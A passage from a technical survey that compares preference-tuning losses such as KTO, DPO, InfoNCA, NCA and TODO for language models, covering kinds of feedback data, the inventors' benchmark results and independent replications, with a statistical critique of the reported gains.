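Splitting preference pairs into separate labels for KTO changes little at the start of training. When every log-ratio is zero and both of KTO's loss weights are 1, KTO raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, each with a gradient coefficient of β/4. DPO does the same with a coefficient of β/2. They diverge later because KTO weights each answer by its own distance from the reference point, while DPO weights both answers by the gap between them.

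However, the conversion adds a judgement that nobody made. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 9 and 8 out of 10, and two answers to a hard prompt deserve 4 and 2. Splitting the pairs labels the 8 as bad and the 4 as good. If scores are available, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a threshold instead, with more weight on extreme scores. A threshold of 6 would label both easy-prompt answers good and both hard-prompt answers bad.

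KTO's derivation does not support either rule in every case, because it measures gains relative to the model's average answer to the same prompt. If the model's answers to the hard prompt average 3, the answer rated 4 is a gain and the split labels it correctly. If they average 6, both recorded answers are losses, and the split trains the model towards an answer worse than its usual one. The ideal threshold therefore differs between prompts and rises as the model improves. A developer could estimate it by scoring a few of the model's own answers to each prompt, but this gives up part of the saving that makes single labels attractive.

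A cheaper precaution is to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers already gave ratings alongside rankings. With both judgements, a developer can identify pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad, and can still use the comparisons to train a model with DPO.

### Few good answers, or one answer per prompt

KTO's results on split pairs might depend on the pairing, since every bad answer has a better one to the same prompt in the data. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded a growing share of the good answers at random before training Llama-7B. When they discarded 90%, there were ten bad answers for every good one, and most bad answers no longer had a counterpart. They raised λ_D to 13.33 and kept λ_U at 1, so the good answers together still had a third more weight than the bad ones. KTO still did better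 than DPO trained on the complete pairs, even though it used 45% fewer answers.

Because the good answers were removed at random, those that remained were a fair sample of the originals. Praise from real users may be concentrated on certain kinds of prompts, and raising λ_D does not correct for that. Raising it also multiplies the influence of each remaining good answer by 13, including any mislabelled ones. The method can fail when the imbalance is more extreme, at least without retuning, as it did when Guo, Li and Chen removed 99% of the good answers in their study of PRO.

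Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset with several answers to many of its prompts, and kept only one answer per prompt. This removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those in the dataset:

| Training | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |

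KTO with one answer per prompt was 3.1 points ahead of DPO, but the intervals overlap widely. If we treat the two sets of judgements as independent, the gap is about one standard error. The result therefore supports the claim that KTO outperforms DPO less strongly than the claim that KTO can match DPO with much less data.

Training on only one answer from each UltraFeedback pair halved the data and lowered KTO's score from 53.5 to 50.0 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 52.6 to 49.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. DPO trained on the full pairs still scored lower, at 40.0 and 44.1, so the second answer was useful to KTO but not essential.

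Experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO doesn't need both answers to a prompt, but they don't test labels that people gave without a comparison. The researchers keep one answer per prompt, which they say removes any trace of paired preferences. The label still comes from a comparison, because an answer counts as good if it was preferred to another answer to the same prompt. A user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen no alternative.

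### More answers to the same prompt

InfoNCA and NCA imply a different way to spend an annotation budget, with more answers to each prompt and a score for each. Chen and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, which has four scored answers per prompt. They always kept the best answer and varied the number of others. The MT-Bench scores below are out of 100:

| Answers per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-Bench | NCA, MT-Bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
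|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

Going from two answers per prompt to four raised every score by between 0.4 and 2.5 points. The number of prompts stayed the same, so the larger set required twice as many answers and ratings. A developer with a fixed budget could instead collect two answers to each of twice as many prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

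It is also unclear how much the scores themselves contributed. At the default α, nearly all the weight usually goes to the best answer, so the others serve as extra rejected examples. Asking annotators which of four answers is best would then give nearly the same training signal as asking for four scores. Detailed scores matter more with a larger α.

DPO can also use all four answers if a developer turns them into several pairs. Chen and colleagues tried two ways to do this. DPO×3 pairs the best answer with each of the other three, while DPO×6 (written DPO×C(4,2) in the paper) uses all six possible pairs. Plain DPO pairs the best answer with one of the others at random. Human raters then compared each model's answers with those of plain DPO.

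The first pushes on the four answers, from best to worst, follow from the losses. They leave out the common factor β and assume a very small α:

| Method | First pushes | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.50, then −0.17 each on average | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO×3 | +1.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO×6 | +1.50, +0.50, −0.50, −1.50 | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
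| InfoNCA | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | +0.38, −0.13, −0.13, −0.13 | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO on combined pairs does worse than InfoNCA and NCA. In the human comparison, DPO×6 did do worse than both, but DPO×3 was slightly ahead of InfoNCA. DPO×3 also scored higher than NCA on AlpacaEval. InfoNCA's clearest advantage over DPO×3 is on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judged.

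The differences in win rate are too small to rank the three best methods. All the percentages are consistent with 80 comparisons, one per MT-Bench question, with a tie counted as half a win. On that count, NCA is one question ahead of DPO×3, which is one ahead of InfoNCA, and each win rate has a standard error of 5 to 6 points.

DPO×3 and InfoNCA may have done about equally well because they first push the model in exactly the same direction, though DPO×3 pushes twice as hard. DPO×6 differs because it also raises the second-best answer, which wins two of its three comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result of DPO×6 to its having no guarantee of reaching the ideal model, but DPO×3 has no such guarantee either. Training on every pair is not harmful in general, since Ouyang and colleagues' reward models learned from all the pairs in each ranking. For a developer who already has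 four rated answers per prompt, DPO×3 is a reasonable alternative to a new objective.

### When neither answer is better

Annotators who compare two answers often find no real difference between them. Unless they can record a tie, the dataset contains an arbitrary winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. Two answers correctly explain that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, yet the dataset marks one as preferred and the other as rejected. DPO trains the model to push their probabilities apart, and at the start of training it gives the pair half the maximum gradient weight.

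Their method, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967. An answer wins only if it is better by a margin m. If d is the implicit reward of the first answer minus that of the second, then

P(first wins) = σ(d − m), P(second wins) = σ(−d − m),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. With m = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, two equal answers tie 24% of the time and each wins 38% of the time. At d = 1, the first answer wins 62% of the time, the second wins 18%, and they tie 20% of the time.

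For a pair with a clear winner, the loss is −log σ(d − m), which is the DPO loss with a margin. The loss for a tie simplifies to

−log σ(d − m) − log σ(−d − m) + constant.

This is the sum of the losses for a win by the first answer and a win by the second. It is lowest at d = 0, so a tie pulls the two implicit rewards together. A developer can get a similar effect from ordinary DPO by entering a tied pair twice, once in each order. InfoNCA and NCA already allow for ties, because two equal scores produce soft labels of ½ each. With those labels, InfoNCA's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are equal, and NCA's is lowest when both answers are as likely as before training.

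Guo, Yin and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of ties. DPO had to treat one of the tied answers as the winner. The figures are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
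| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO was ahead in every comparison, but its largest lead, 4.8 points, came from data without ties, so that lead must come from the margin or from chance. Adding 10 or 20% ties improved DPO's average on Mistral, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that false winners harm DPO. On Llama, no method beat the 71.1 average of the model before preference tuning by more than 0.1 points.

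The MT-Bench results are also mixed. On UltraFeedback, adding 20% ties lowered Mistral's score from 5.94 to 5.55 with DPO and raised it from 5.85 to 5.96 with TODO. On human votes from a chatbot comparison website, adding ties raised the scores of both methods. KTO's scores changed by less than 0.1 on either dataset and were always below TODO's. Recording ties takes almost no extra effort and prevents false labels, but there is only modest evidence that it improves the trained model.

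A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. TODO, InfoNCA and NCA treat these cases alike. KTO could distinguish them if annotators recorded which kind of tie it was.

### What users do and say

Asking for feedback interrupts people, so developers may prefer to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examine signals such as copying an answer in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Copying suggests satisfaction, but a satisfied user may read an answer and move on, so the data contain good examples and unlabelled ones but no definite bad ones. People are also more likely to copy some kinds of answers than others, whatever their quality.

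A made-up example shows how this bias affects KTO. Suppose that factual answers and conversational replies are equally common and satisfy users 60% of the time. Users copy half of the satisfactory factual answers but only 5% of the satisfactory replies. They copy nothing unsatisfactory, so they copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all replies. If a developer labels every uncopied response as bad, 43% of the factual answers labeled bad and 59% of the replies labeled bad are actually satisfactory.

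Adjusting λ_D for the overall shortage of good labels does not remove the bias. Giving good and bad labels equal total weight requires λ_D ≈ 5.1. For every 100 factual answers, the good labels then have a total weight of 152 and the bad labels 70. For every 100 replies, the good labels have a total weight of 15 and the bad labels 97. KTO would therefore favour the recorded factual answers and suppress the recorded replies, although users liked both equally. BCO's prompt weights would balance the labels within each kind of prompt, but they would not identify the satisfactory answers among those labelled bad.

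Wang, Yang and colleagues address both problems with ImplicitRM, a reward model with separate parts for estimating the probability that an answer is satisfactory and the probability that the user would act on it. An uncopied answer then counts as partly good and partly bad. With the true probabilities from the example, an uncopied factual answer would count as 43% good.

The paper tests the method on copying simulated from three labelled datasets. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 15% of the variation in the true labels when it treated every uncopied answer as bad, and 52% with the method. On a safety dataset, the method raised the figure from 55% to 79%. The simulation assumes that nobody copies a bad answer, and the paper leaves accidental clicks to future work.

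The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also requires its estimated probabilities to be correct. Logs show only the product of satisfaction and the tendency to act. A 3% copying rate is consistent with 60% satisfaction and a 5% tendency to copy, or with 6% satisfaction and a 50% tendency. Without further assumptions, more logs would not distinguish these cases, but a small sample of explicit ratings for each kind of prompt could.

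Users' written reactions can also be misleading feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model shopped for simulated users during the day and was trained each night on attempts that the users seemed to approve of. A separate model classified the users' reactions. In one experiment, it classified messages such as warm thanks for trying as signs of success. Three of five training runs collapsed after the first night, each having trained on one to three failed attempts that were misclassified this way.

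Kongsilp then changed the reader to check first whether the user had given a clear verdict. The new version misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). For two weeks, four of the five runs stayed fairly close to those trained on true outcomes. They later declined because clear verdicts were scarce, although their lessons remained clean.

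Interpreting users' reactions accurately was not enough when users could not see the outcome. In a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to update. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it selected, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

These experiments used simulated users and supervised fine-tuning, with some DPO, so they do not measure the effects of KTO. KTO tends to discount surprising labels, but this would offer little protection at the start of training, because every answer then lies near the reference point and has nearly its maximum influence. Developers who collect thumbs-up ratings for tasks with checkable results should check a sample of those results before training on the ratings.

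### Good or bad in what respect?

A thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write that KTO's labels reflect an unknown mixture of criteria. For example, the most popular comment is the funniest in some online forums but usually the most correct on a mathematics site. Their alternative is to judge whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy or clarity. They prefer yes/no judgements to scales because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 means, and single answers to pairs because people more often comment on one thing than compare two.

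The researchers built such data from 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles from the comments and had to cite the passage that supported each one. The researchers discarded principles that an answer only partly satisfied, about 14%, and then kept only those for which all the annotators had expressed a similar principle. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 different wordings. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and the majority agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

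Reward models trained on these judgements did better than Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data, and their users can choose which principle to apply. Using several principles is harder with KTO, which accepts one label per example. If an answer is accurate but unclear and is labelled both good and bad, the two labels cancel out in training when they have equal weights. A developer could include the principle in the prompt, train on one principle at a time, or combine the principles with a reward model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used a reward model and reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how well KTO would work with the same judgements.

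### Matching feedback to objectives

Where a developer can still choose what to collect, comparisons suit annotators who lack a shared standard, and single labels suit products whose users see one answer at a time. For data that already exist, the form of the feedback narrows the choice as follows:

| Feedback available | Direct use | Use after conversion | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer preferred to another | DPO, IPO, pairwise NCA, PRO | KTO or BCO, by splitting pairs | Splitting mislabels pairs that are both good or both bad |
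| Comparisons with ties | TODO | DPO, with ties entered in both orders; InfoNCA or NCA, with equal scores | A tie does not say whether the answers were good |
| Scores for several answers per prompt | InfoNCA, NCA, PRO | DPO×3; KTO, with a threshold | A small α makes little use of the scores |
| A score for one answer per prompt | None of DPO, InfoNCA or NCA | KTO or BCO, with a threshold | One threshold may not suit every prompt |
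| Good/bad labels for single answers | KTO, BCO, PRO; DDRO and RDRO if the reference model wrote the answers | DPO, if a prompt has both a good and a bad answer | Annotators differ in strictness, and labels may be unbalanced |
| Copies, clicks and similar behaviour | None without assumptions about silent users | A reward model such as ImplicitRM, then reinforcement learning | Silence does not mean dissatisfaction |
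| Yes/no judgements on stated principles | A reward model that takes the principle as input | KTO, for one principle at a time | Principles can conflict within one answer |

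## What did the inventors' own comparisons find?

A developer with ordinary preference pairs can train with DPO, KTO or NCA, so the choice depends on which produces the best model. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO, and Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA and NCA with DPO, IPO and KTO. Stronger models have since replaced the Pythia, Llama and Mistral models that both teams used in their 2024 papers, so the differences between the methods matter more than the scores.

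### KTO and DPO at seven sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, a set of preferences inferred from Reddit votes. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh announced the release of the resulting 56 models, which cover seven sizes and eight training methods.

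GPT-4 compared each model's answers with dataset answers of the kind used for supervised fine-tuning, judging them on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of the dataset answers, so even a 50% win rate was hard to reach.

KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01 after a correction for multiple comparisons) but not at 13 billion. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

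Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the two methods diverge only in models with enough capacity. Size alone cannot explain the pattern, because the gap was significant in Llama 7B but absent in the larger Pythia 12B. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, DPO and the other established methods in the study added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning, which left little room for a difference.

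### Training without supervised fine-tuning

The significant results therefore come from a shortened procedure that skips supervised fine-tuning, a step most developers take. With the 13 and 30 billion parameter Llama models, KTO was the only method in the study that performed about as well alone as it did after supervised fine-tuning.

Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO made answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly the same. GPT-4 had to consider conciseness when judging the answers, so the rambling probably explains much of DPO's deficit. KTO therefore has a practical advantage for anyone who wants to skip supervised fine-tuning, but this result is little evidence of how the two losses compare when that stage is included, as it usually is.

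Supervised fine-tuning did not always fix the problem. In one published sample, a user asks Llama 30B for television shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The KTO version names three and stops. The DPO version, which had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, prints asterisks where the titles should be and then writes several further exchanges, including the user's messages. A single sample cannot show how often this happened.

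### KTO and DPO on UltraFeedback

The largest differences appeared in a second experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues took a version of Mistral 7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning, known as Zephyr-β-SFT, and trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback:

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
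| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 |

GSM8K accounts for 60% of KTO's lead in the average. Without it, the lead shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.8. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 questions better than the full test of 1,319. Even with only 200 questions, the 13.5-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so the random choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. But each method had only one training run, and the result may depend on the data. On a different preference dataset, with each method tuned separately, *PORT* (2024) reports GSM8K scores of 58.9 for DPO and 54.6 for KTO.

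On TydiQA, KTO scored about 5 points below both DPO and the starting model. This result is in the paper's appendix. The corresponding table in the main text includes only the first four tests, all of which favour KTO. The loss may not be typical of the method, since KTO trained on one answer per prompt scored 37.7, slightly above DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported AlpacaEval 2 win rates without the length correction that later researchers often apply. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which still includes KTO and DPO as baselines, uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure because preference training can lengthen answers.

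### Was the comparison fair to DPO?

The shared learning rate was DPO's default, which is lower than the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so KTO was at a disadvantage. However, they did not tune the rate for DPO on this model and dataset either. DPO raised the average by only 0.2 points, so the model may have needed a different rate or longer training. The paper also reports tests of KTO at its recommended rate on the newer Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, but no DPO results for comparison.

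KTO may also have had more updates than DPO in a single pass through the data. The experiments used batches of 32 examples, and an example is a pair of answers for DPO but a single answer for KTO, so KTO would make twice as many updates. The run with one answer per prompt halves KTO's data and so brings its number of updates back to DPO's. KTO still scored well above DPO on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard in that run, so extra updates can explain only a small part of the difference.

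### What human raters preferred

For the human evaluation, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant with each method and drew 256 conversations from the test set. Workers at an annotation company saw the model's reply and the dataset's and chose the more appropriate one. They skipped questions that needed expert knowledge, such as programming, which left 214 comparisons per method.

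| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 72.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% |

The human figures correspond to 156 wins for KTO and 133 for DPO. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors if the two sets of judgements are treated as independent. Ethayarajh and colleagues report it as significant at p < 0.05. GPT-4's judgements also favoured KTO, but the gap was not significant.

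This is the best evidence in the paper that KTO can beat DPO on conversation quality, because it does not depend on an automated judge. However, it covers only one dataset, one base model and one training run per method, and the workers never compared a KTO answer directly with a DPO answer. The evaluation also excluded technical questions, so it cannot support the gains on mathematics.

The evaluation also casts doubt on GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 68.7% of KTO's answers and 65.9% of DPO's, but two judges choosing independently, with the win rates in the table, would agree about 57% and 52% of the time. Because GPT-4's agreement with people was only modestly above chance, small differences in its win rates are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

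Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the same dataset to test the effect of sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. KTO had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than DPO at every temperature from 0 to 1, so the choice of temperature probably doesn't explain KTO's lead. However, the judge was again a version of GPT-4.

### InfoNCA and NCA on rated answers

Chen and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B and also used UltraFeedback. Their main comparison gave InfoNCA and NCA all four scored answers to each prompt, while KTO, IPO and DPO received pairs. AlpacaEval here is the original version, in which models compete with an older and weaker opponent:

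| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 6.45 | 85.20% | Not reported |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93% | Not reported |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62% | Not reported |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

All five methods improved on the starting model, but the best and worst differ by only 2 points on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1 point. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 93.78%, and LLaMA2-chat-70B scored 92.66%, higher than any of the five methods, despite an MT-Bench score of only 6.86.

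The differences on MT-Bench are larger, but they reflect both the loss and the data. With only two answers per prompt, InfoNCA and NCA scored almost the same as DPO, and IPO scored higher than both. The advantage of InfoNCA and NCA over DPO therefore depended on the two additional answers, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' explanation.

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such benchmarks to match the scores used in training. A method that learns the quirks of GPT-4's ratings more thoroughly would therefore do better even if people rated the answers differently.

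Only the human comparison is free of this problem, and it was small. If raters made 80 judgements, one per conversation, NCA's win rate is about 1.7 standard errors above 50% and InfoNCA's about 1.2. The percentages also fit 160 judgements, one per turn, which would raise these figures to 2.4 and 1.8, but that would overstate the evidence because two turns of one conversation are not independent. The results favour the new methods but are not conclusive.

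KTO had the lowest MT-Bench score of the five methods and the second-highest AlpacaEval score. Chen and colleagues used the learning rate that KTO's inventors recommend, 5 × 10⁻⁶, so a low learning rate does not explain the poor MT-Bench result. They also tried five values of β for KTO and found that 0.01 worked best. On the same starting model and dataset, KTO looked clearly better than DPO in its inventors' tests and roughly level with DPO in Chen and colleagues' tests. KTO's lead in its inventors' tests came mostly from mathematics and reasoning, while Chen and colleagues tested general conversation.

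The methods were not tuned equally. KTO and IPO each had five settings to choose from, while Chen and colleagues ran a grid search over eight values of β and five of α for their own methods, InfoNCA and NCA. They report the search results as MT-Bench scores. If they also used those scores to choose the defaults, their methods had more chances to find a setting that did well on the main benchmark by luck. The table also labels its DPO entry Zephyr-β, the name of a model that Hugging Face released in 2023. If the scores belong to that release, its training recipe may have differed from the one used for the other methods.

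### NCA and DPO on reasoning

Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for complex reasoning. They combined its 220,000 pairs with 340,000 from UltraFeedback and made one pass through the mixture. They trained Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B, which routes each token through a few of its eight expert subnetworks:

| Test | 7B before | 7B DPO | 7B NCA | 8×7B before | 8×7B DPO | 8×7B NCA |
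|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
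| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

LeetCode and HumanEval test programming. GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv consist mostly of school-level word problems, while MATH and TheoremQA are harder.

On the 7B model, the three sets of word problems account for 98% of NCA's lead over DPO. The averages of the other five tests are almost equal, at 22.7 for NCA and 22.4 for DPO. DPO improved six of the eight scores, but a fall of 16.4 points on GSM-Plus cancelled most of the gain. This fall is odd because the model improved on the two similar sets of word problems. The cause might be something other than arithmetic, such as failing to state the answer in the expected form, but Chen and colleagues do not break down the errors.

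The starting point may also explain some of NCA's success on the smaller model. NCA raised the 7B model's average by 11.2 points, but the 8×7B model's by only 1.6. The 8×7B model had already had supervised fine-tuning on UltraInteract's preferred solutions, while the 7B model had not. NCA tends to make preferred answers more likely, so it could have taught the 7B model some of what supervised fine-tuning would have. A test of supervised fine-tuning alone on the same solutions would have separated this effect from NCA's other effects.

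On the 8×7B model, NCA led DPO by 7.8 points, mainly because DPO lowered the average score by 6.2. DPO's losses were largest on SVAMP, HumanEval and ASDiv. NCA lowered only one score, by 0.6 points. Its largest gain was on LeetCode, where the percentages are consistent with 38 of 180 problems solved, up from 30. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that NCA preserves existing reasoning ability than that it creates new ability.

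Both methods used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, taken from an existing recipe for reasoning models. Using the same settings keeps the comparison simple, but it does not show how well DPO would have done with settings tuned for it. This matters because Chen and colleagues found in their UltraFeedback search that DPO could collapse at some settings, while NCA did not. NCA's greater tolerance for poor settings is useful in itself, since developers cannot always search for good ones. The UltraInteract comparison did not include KTO or IPO.

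### When the inventors recommend DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice when outputs are labeled good or bad, especially when one label is much more common than the other. For preference pairs, they recommend DPO only if the data are fairly clean and consistent. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

The advice to avoid DPO on very noisy data comes from the theoretical analysis in "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization", which does not explain how a developer should measure whether a dataset is too noisy for DPO. The paper attributes KTO's success on UltraFeedback to noise, which even GPT-4's labels can contain, but a poorly tuned DPO run could produce the same result.

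Chen and colleagues favour NCA for mathematics and programming, and DPO for general requests such as summarisation and role-play. Their figures support NCA fairly strongly for mathematics, but the programming results are mixed. NCA did better with the 8×7B model, but with the 7B model DPO solved about eight more of HumanEval's 164 problems, while NCA solved about two more LeetCode problems.

The inventors' UltraFeedback results do not support their recommendation of DPO for general requests. With two answers per prompt, NCA and DPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench, and with four, human raters favoured NCA. The inventors base the recommendation on the argument that such requests have many good answers.

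They also propose NCA as an alternative when DPO training is unstable. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, uses NCA throughout for this reason, with correct solutions as the preferred answers and incorrect ones as the rejected.

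## Do the results hold in independent comparisons?

Independent researchers have not found the large leads over DPO first reported for KTO and NCA. In the one study that tuned NCA and DPO in the same way, DPO did better on chat and mathematics, and the two tied on summaries. KTO beats DPO in some set-ups and loses in others.

Many published comparisons come from people promoting another method. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) in 2024, and claims for further DPO variants followed. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) argue that such claims often depend on set-up details that nobody examined closely. They also point out that Saeidi and colleagues, who had no method to promote, used one model size and a fixed β in an earlier comparison, *Insights into Alignment*.

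### Eight losses tuned alike

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared NCA with DPO, IPO and five other losses. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then trained it on preference pairs. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

Four of the eight losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, uses no reference model and requires a margin between the two scores. ORPO compares the two answers' odds, π/(1 − π), where π is an answer's probability adjusted for length.

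The other four are pointwise, so they push each answer towards or away from a level of its own. They are NCA; ASFT, which uses the same odds as ORPO; Cal-DPO, which adds a target for each answer's log-ratio to a DPO-like loss; and APO-Zero, which minimises σ(r_θ(x, y_l)) − σ(r_θ(x, y_w)).

The table gives the best result for each loss. GPT-4o judged the summaries of Reddit posts against reference summaries. The chat column is the win rate on Arena-Hard after training on UltraFeedback. The mathematics columns average six tests that a program can grade.

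| Loss | Form | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
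| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

On summaries, the 500 test prompts give each win rate a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only ASFT differs clearly from the other losses. On chat, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. If being pairwise or pointwise made no difference, the chance of this ordering would be 1 in 70. The confidence intervals of DPO and NCA do not overlap. Mistral 7B showed the same split on both chat benchmarks, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed no clear split.

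Reporting only the best setting for each loss favours losses with more settings to try, and more were tried for some losses than for others. However, the ranking does not depend on a single best run for each loss. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best settings of each loss on the 8B model, every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise loss on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

### Does the pairwise form explain the difference?

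Pairwise and pointwise losses often differ in other ways too, so the cleanest test keeps the score the same and changes only the form. ORPO and ASFT share the odds score. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more such pairs. One uses the score from a method called AlphaPO, which is a curved function of the average token probability. The other uses a score based on π_ref/π_θ, from a variant of DPO that measures drift in the opposite direction. On the average of the mathematics tests, the pairwise form won every time:

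| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| π_ref/π_θ | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The differences are at most 0.7 points on the 7B model and between 0.9 and 2.4 points on the 14B model. The form therefore seems to matter, but only by a couple of points.

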